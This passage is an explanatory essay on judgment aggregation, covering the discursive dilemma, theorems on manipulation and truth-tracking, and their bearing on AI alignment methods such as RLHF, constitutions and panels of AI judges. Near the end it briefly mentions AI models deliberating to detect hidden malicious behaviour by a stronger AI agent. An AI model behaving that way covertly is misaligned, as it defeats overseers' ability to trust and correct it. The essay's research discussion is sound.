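Dietrich and List proved in their 2026 paper that the link between independence and honesty is general. They say a member can manipulate the group's answer to a question if that answer differs from the member's own and the member could bring it closer by giving a false report on that question or another. By their Theorem 2, a rule that accepts every profile of consistent estimates can be free of manipulation only if it satisfies independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Without independence, a member can sometimes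 shift one answer by lying about another question, as Judge 1 does. If a rule violates reinforcement monotonicity, a member can sometimes shift an answer by lying about that same question. For example, an expert who thinks the panel's average is too low can raise it by exaggerating her own estimate.

Theorem 3 combines this with the same paper's impossibility result. If three or more questions are connected in the way that causes the impossibility, no manipulation-free rule can accept every profile, treat members equally, stay neutral between two opposing camps and always give consistent results. Taking the median on each question resists manipulation but can give inconsistent results. Taking medians only on the premises restores consistency and protects the results on the premises from manipulation, but members can still misreport a premise to change the conclusion.

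Dietrich and List add that a member who has an opportunity to manipulate the result will not necessarily lie. To do so, the member must know roughly how the others will vote and care more about the result than about being truthful. Judges who discuss a case at length before voting will often know how the others will vote. Whether they care more about the result than about being truthful is an empirical question that these theorems do not address.

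Some computer scientists have looked for protection against lying in the difficulty of working out which lie would succeed. Endriss and colleagues showed that the premise-based rule is easy to compute, since it only requires counting the votes on each premise and working out the conclusions. Deciding whether a member can gain by misreporting under it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The result assumes that members count disagreements on all propositions equally, and it describes the worst case on large agendas. In a small case like Judge 1's, a successful lie is easy to find.

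Majority and supermajority voting are also easy to compute. The distance-based rule is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and this time the group faces the difficulty, because it has to find the closest coherent view. The court has only four coherent views to compare, but an agenda with 30 unrelated premises has more than a billion. Endriss and colleagues suggest that shortcuts developed for a similar voting rule might make the calculation manageable in practice. The group could also consider only the judgment sets its members submitted, which is much faster but would leave the three judges in the same tie.

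### Which rule finds the truth more often

If the questions have correct answers, a group may care most about getting them right. The classic result on how well majority voting does this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It applies when an odd number of people judge one yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance above one half of being right. The majority is then right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

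Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, used this theorem to compare the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. Suppose that each of three judges is right about each premise with probability 0.7, independently of the other judges and of the other premise. A majority is right about a given premise if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If both premises are true, the premise-based rule reaches the correct verdict only when the majority is right on each premise, which has probability 0.784² ≈ 0.61. Under the conclusion-based rule, a judge votes "liable" only if they get both premises right, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. The probability that at least two judges do so is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.49.

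If only one premise is true, the defendant is not liable. The premise-based rule goes wrong only if the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, with probability 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 0.17, so it is right 83 per cent of the time. A single judge makes the corresponding mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and so votes correctly with probability 0.79. The majority on the conclusion is then right with probability 0.79³ + 3 × 0.79² × 0.21 ≈ 0.89. The same method covers the case in which both premises are false:

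| True premises | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Which rule is right more often overall depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, both rules are right in about 81 per cent of cases. If each is true four times in five, the premise-based rule is right in 70 per cent of cases and the conclusion-based rule in 63 per cent. If each is true one time in five, the conclusion-based rule is right in 93 per cent and the premise-based rule in 90 per cent.

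The conclusion-based rule leads because judges can reach the right verdict by mistake. When there was a contract but no breach, a judge who gets both points wrong still votes "not liable". If a correct verdict counts only when the majority behind it was also right about both premises, the premise-based rule succeeds 61 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based rule 49 per cent, whichever premises are true. Bovens and Rabinowicz proved that the premise-based rule always does better by this standard, since a majority that is right about both premises guarantees a correct majority on each. If any correct verdict counts, the premise-based rule still usually does better. The conclusion-based rule tends to do relatively better in small groups, when members are less reliable and when the premises are seldom true.

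The choice therefore depends on what the verdict is for. A court that publishes its reasoning as a guide to later cases has reason to prefer the premise-based rule, even where that rule reaches the wrong verdict slightly more often. In a large group whose members are right about each premise between 50 and about 71 per cent of the time, the premise-based rule is almost certain to reach the right verdict for the right reasons, and the conclusion-based rule is almost certain not to.

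Dietrich and List extended the jury theorem to numerical estimates and to several questions at once. Their starting point is a contest at an English fair, reported by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, in which about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. According to their Theorem 4, the median becomes more accurate on every question as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if three assumptions hold:

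- Members' estimates are independent of one another, given the true values.
- All members are equally reliable.
- On every question, each member has a better than even chance of not guessing too low and a better than even chance of not guessing too high.

Since the true answers are consistent with one another, the risk of an inconsistent set of medians then shrinks towards zero. For yes-or-no questions the median is the majority view, so a large enough court should avoid the discursive dilemma if its judges meet the theorem's assumptions. The judges in the example do not meet the third. When both premises are true, each judge has only a 49 per cent chance of being right about liability, despite being fairly reliable on the premises.

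Dietrich and List themselves call the assumptions very unrealistic. Unequal ability is the smallest problem, because members need only be competent on average. Independence is harder to secure because, as List says in LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), people often rely on similar information, influence one another or react to the same outside factors. Shared evidence can also mislead everyone at once. If members only *tend* to be competent, meaning that helpful situations are more likely than equally misleading ones, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones. But their accuracy usually levels off short of certainty, so consistency is no longer guaranteed.

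One of Dietrich and List's two proposals for groups in that position is to use the median only when, for any two members, one gives values at least as high as the other's on every question. Some member then holds the median view on every question, as in List's aligned profiles. The three economic forecasters do not meet this condition, because those with higher productivity estimates have lower employment estimates.

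The other proposal is a premise-based rule for numbers. The forecasters would keep their medians for productivity and employment and accept the product, 2,756 billion euros, as their GDP forecast. The result is always consistent, but it depends on which quantities count as premises. If the panel had started with its median forecasts for GDP and employment, it would have derived a productivity of about 111,500 euros. Dietrich and List think the method works well when some variables clearly depend on others, but warn that there may be no clear way to tell which variables do in a system as interconnected as an economy or the climate.

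## What AI alignment has taken from the theory

Developers who train an AI model on people's opinions have to combine those opinions. Alignment researchers have mostly drawn on the theory of preference aggregation, which deals with rankings. They have taken much less from List and Pettit, although a few have applied the discursive dilemma directly.

### How training combines opinions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The usual formula for the prediction is the Bradley–Terry model:

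chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split. If two thirds of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.69.

Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with a constitution, a written list of principles. A model uses the principles to revise its own answers and then to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons train the reward model. People still have to decide what the constitution contains.

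### The case for choosing the rule openly

RLHF treats each comparison as a noisy reading of a single true standard of quality. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that raters often disagree because they hold different values. Training then aggregates their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule openly, using results from social choice theory about the alternatives. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, overlook less and win wider acceptance.

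Their simplest proposal changes one step of RLHF. A jury, instead of one person, ranks several answers to a prompt. A voting rule merges the jury's rankings, and the merged ranking trains the reward model. The choice of rule can decide the result, as in their example of 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
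| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B comes first.

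In another version of the proposal, the developer trains a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer. The developer could then simulate a representative population and combine its ratings by a chosen rule.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters. Raters would explain their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and to combine those ratings into an overall one. Of all their proposals, this comes closest to the premise-based rule, because it collects people's reasons as well as their conclusions. But it uses ratings instead of yes-or-no judgments, and no agreed principle links the reasons to the conclusion.

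The paper cites List and Pettit once, to support a warning that careless aggregation can produce inconsistent conclusions. Its impact statement adds an example with the same structure as the contract case. In the example, three evaluators agree that a model should give an output if and only if it is both safe and helpful. A majority finds the output safe and a majority finds it helpful, but two of the three want to withhold it.

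Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theory has remedies, such as distance-based rules. As in the contract case, the usual distance measure leaves the three evaluators' positions tied, so the developer would still need a tie-breaking rule or a different measure.

### What standard training already does

Two years later, the emphasis was still on preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on aggregating human feedback, and none of its 145 references is to List and Pettit. It describes even a constitution as a product of "preference aggregation over normative principles".

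The survey identifies the rule that standard reward learning applies. Under ideal conditions, reward learning ranks answers by their Borda scores, here meaning the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. When the learned rewards fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

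If the 23 voters were raters, C would win 54 per cent of its comparisons, B 52 per cent and A 43 per cent. The reward model would favour C, although 13 of the 23 prefer B to C. Many developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. Training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Here each answer wins one, so all three tie.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce easily. If we add a copy of B that every voter ranks just below B, B overtakes C by 47 points to 35. A weighted form of training can reduce this effect, but the developer has to define how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

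The ideal conditions are complete information about people's preferences and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score all answers with one set of parameters, and the survey reports a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked one.

Some newer methods avoid a single ranking. Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. For the 23 voters, that mixture gives B 64 per cent of the time, A 27 per cent and C, the Borda winner, only 9 per cent. A majority cycle is a kind of inconsistent judgment set, so this is one way to choose answers without removing the inconsistency. It suits choosing between acceptable answers better than judging whether a request is dangerous, because that judgment should not change from one conversation to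 the next.

### A refusal decided in two ways

Here is an illustration, adapted from the "safe and helpful" example. A constitution tells a model to refuse a request if and only if answering is risky and the information is hard to find elsewhere. Three raters accept this principle and consider one request:

| | Risky? | Hard to find? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no |
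| Rater 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Under the conclusion-based rule, the developer collects only the raters' verdicts and trains the model on the majority verdict, which is to answer, by two raters to one. Under the premise-based rule, the raters vote on the two findings and the developer then applies the principle, so the model should refuse.

RLHF can also turn a narrow majority into near-certainty. The two-to-one split gives answering a score about 0.69 higher than refusing. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of answering by 2^β, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. A model that originally answered half of such requests would answer two thirds of them with β at 1 and 97 per cent with β at 5.

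Verdicts alone also don't show why the raters disagree. The developer would see the same two-to-one split if Raters 1 and 2 both thought the request harmless. But Rater 1 thinks it risky and would refuse if the information were hard to find. A developer who had recorded the raters' findings could apply them to that case.

Neither rule is always more cautious. In the refusal example, the premise-based rule withholds an answer that two raters would give, but in the "safe and helpful" example it releases an output that two evaluators would withhold. The results differ because the principle in the first example sets the conditions for refusing, while the principle in the second sets the conditions for answering.

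The same problem can arise earlier, when people write the constitution. Conitzer and colleagues mention Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project that used public input to write one. If members of the public voted on logically connected principles one at a time, they could adopt a contradictory list even if each voter was consistent. A language model could instead draft a collective statement from people's written views. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compares this step to aggregation in the classical theory and asks what would guarantee participants equality and fair representation. The comparison is loose, because the drafting model need not follow any fixed rule that one could test against List and Pettit's conditions.

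### Language models as inconsistent groups

In an earlier experiment, Betz and Richardson (2022) used the discursive dilemma to explain why language models contradict themselves. Their paper, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, cites a model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. They suspected that training on many people's texts works like a separate vote on every sentence, which would expose a model to the dilemma.

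To test this, they invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which can stand for "taller than" and "shorter than". They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking of some of the named items, and trained a small model on each society's texts. They then removed the relation from a sentence and treated the model's probability for each option as its degree of belief.

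When more than two thirds of the authors could express a view on a sentence, the model's degree of belief was usually within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the share who agreed with it. The match was much worse for sentences on which fewer authors could express a view.

Because these are degrees of belief and not judgments, Betz and Richardson needed a graded test of consistency. Given three sentences that cannot all be true, the model fails the test if its two lowest degrees of belief in them add up to more than 1. A majority cycle among three authors fails because two thirds of the authors support each sentence, and two thirds plus two thirds is more than 1.

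Some models failed as many as one test in five. Models tended to fail more often when the vote shares in their society also failed more often, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson took this as strong evidence that aggregation caused the contradictions. The correlation is good evidence of a link, but it accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in failure rates between models.

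Their remedy borrows from reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting beliefs to one another until they fit. Each model wrote consequences of sentences to which it gave a high probability and was then trained on these texts. In one group of societies, with 15 authors of diverse views, failures fell from about 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. More training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. In List and Pettit's terms, the remedy gives up independence, because the probability the model gives one sentence comes to depend on those it gives others.

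Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that similar self-training also brought models' degrees of belief into line with the laws of probability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns reflective equilibrium into practical algorithms for large language models and links it to greater accuracy. There is less support for aggregation as the cause of models' contradictions than for these methods of reducing them. Betz and Richardson left open how far aggregation explains contradictions in models trained on ordinary language, which is far messier than a list of height comparisons.

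### Ranges of acceptable answers

Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, used the premise-based idea more directly. Miller's main subject is how the law should derive a community's standards from its members' views, but the model also applies to a developer who wants to know whether an AI system's answers lean too far left or right. Each evaluator reports a range of acceptable positions on a line, and the group must settle on one range.

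Suppose three evaluators accept positions from 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5, respectively. If they decide on each position by majority vote, they accept those from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 but reject those between 3 and 4. The system could then lean slightly to either side but could not take a position in the middle.

Miller's *endpoint rules* avoid this by setting the lower and upper limits separately. The median version uses the middle of the three lower limits, 2, and the middle of the three upper limits, 5. An answer at 3.5 is acceptable under this rule, although two of the three evaluators reject it. One thinks it is too far right and the other too far left, so neither objection has a majority. Miller describes this as a form of premise-based aggregation and cites List and Pettit for the formal theory.

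The endpoint rules can also be stricter or more lenient than the median. With *n* evaluators, they take the *p*-th lowest lower limit and the *q*-th highest upper limit, and these limits never cross if *p* + *q* is at most *n* + 1. Miller proved that these are the only rules that treat evaluators alike, give nobody a reason to misreport, and shift the group's range by the same amount when all the evaluators' ranges shift equally.

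The protection against misreporting assumes that evaluators want the group's whole range to be close to their own. Someone who only wants one answer rejected can still gain by lying. The evaluator whose true range is 2 to 3 could report 4.2 to 4.8, which would change the group's range to 4 to 5 and exclude the answer at 3.5. Judge 1 misreported in the same way in the contract case.

Miller also gives a reason for alignment to start from judgments instead of preferences. A person may think an act acceptable and still wish it were banned, or the reverse. RLHF usually asks which of two answers is better, which does not reveal whether either is acceptable. However, Miller's results are mathematical and cover only positions on a single line, and Miller says questions with two or more dimensions are much harder.

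### Panels of AI judges

Developers now often use AI models to judge other models' answers, and some combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this hope only if the judges err independently. This is statistical independence, which is unrelated to the independence condition on aggregation rules.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine models from seven families. On each of three datasets the models judged 1,000 items, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

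9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, and on each of the other two datasets the best single model beat the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Changing the prompts made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Newer models have since overtaken several of these judges, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

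Dietrich and List's result that large groups tend to become consistent also assumes independence, so developers can't count on removing contradictions by adding more models of the same kind. Nine identical judges would be exactly as consistent as one, so a panel of similar judges may contradict itself less often, but its members would also make the same mistakes. Kohli's models judged each item separately, so the study does not show how often a panel would contradict itself on linked questions like those in the refusal example.

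Discussion between models may help where adding more votes does not. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google deliberated on tasks that included estimation, forecasting and detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent. Deliberation improved their collective judgments beyond what aggregation alone achieved, and it also improved their individual judgments. The paper limits this finding to models from different families. In Kohli's panel, however, using different families did not make the votes independent, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies.

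### Choices that come before aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, had already objected to building AI on society's aggregate views. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view until designers decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers cannot leave these decisions to the aggregation process, because someone has to set it up. Women in many countries, for example, first gained the vote through elections in which only men could vote.

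Baum's examples show how much can depend on these choices. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast and pollute more, at the expense of everyone outside it. Studies of how much people discount future gains and losses have produced annual rates from minus 6 per cent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. An AI system could therefore give the future a great deal of weight or none, depending on how its designers measured people's views. Baum concludes that these decisions deserve more attention than whether to use social choice.

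Conitzer and colleagues can reply that they address all three decisions. They discuss choosing raters the way members of a citizens' assembly are chosen, letting people give feedback in different forms, and comparing aggregation rules by their properties. They also suggest that representatives could speak for small children and animals. Developers using ordinary RLHF make the same decisions less visibly, and Baum concedes that an ethical code chosen by designers raises similar problems, such as whether to count future generations.

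This answers the charge that social choice theory leaves out the earlier decisions, but it does not make those decisions neutral. Theory can show that one rule resists near-duplicates and another resists lying, but designers still have to decide which property matters more. The refusal example supports Baum on this point, since the model's behaviour depends on the rule even when the raters and their views stay the same. It also shows that measurement can settle the choice of rule in advance, because a developer who has asked raters only for verdicts cannot later apply the premise-based rule.
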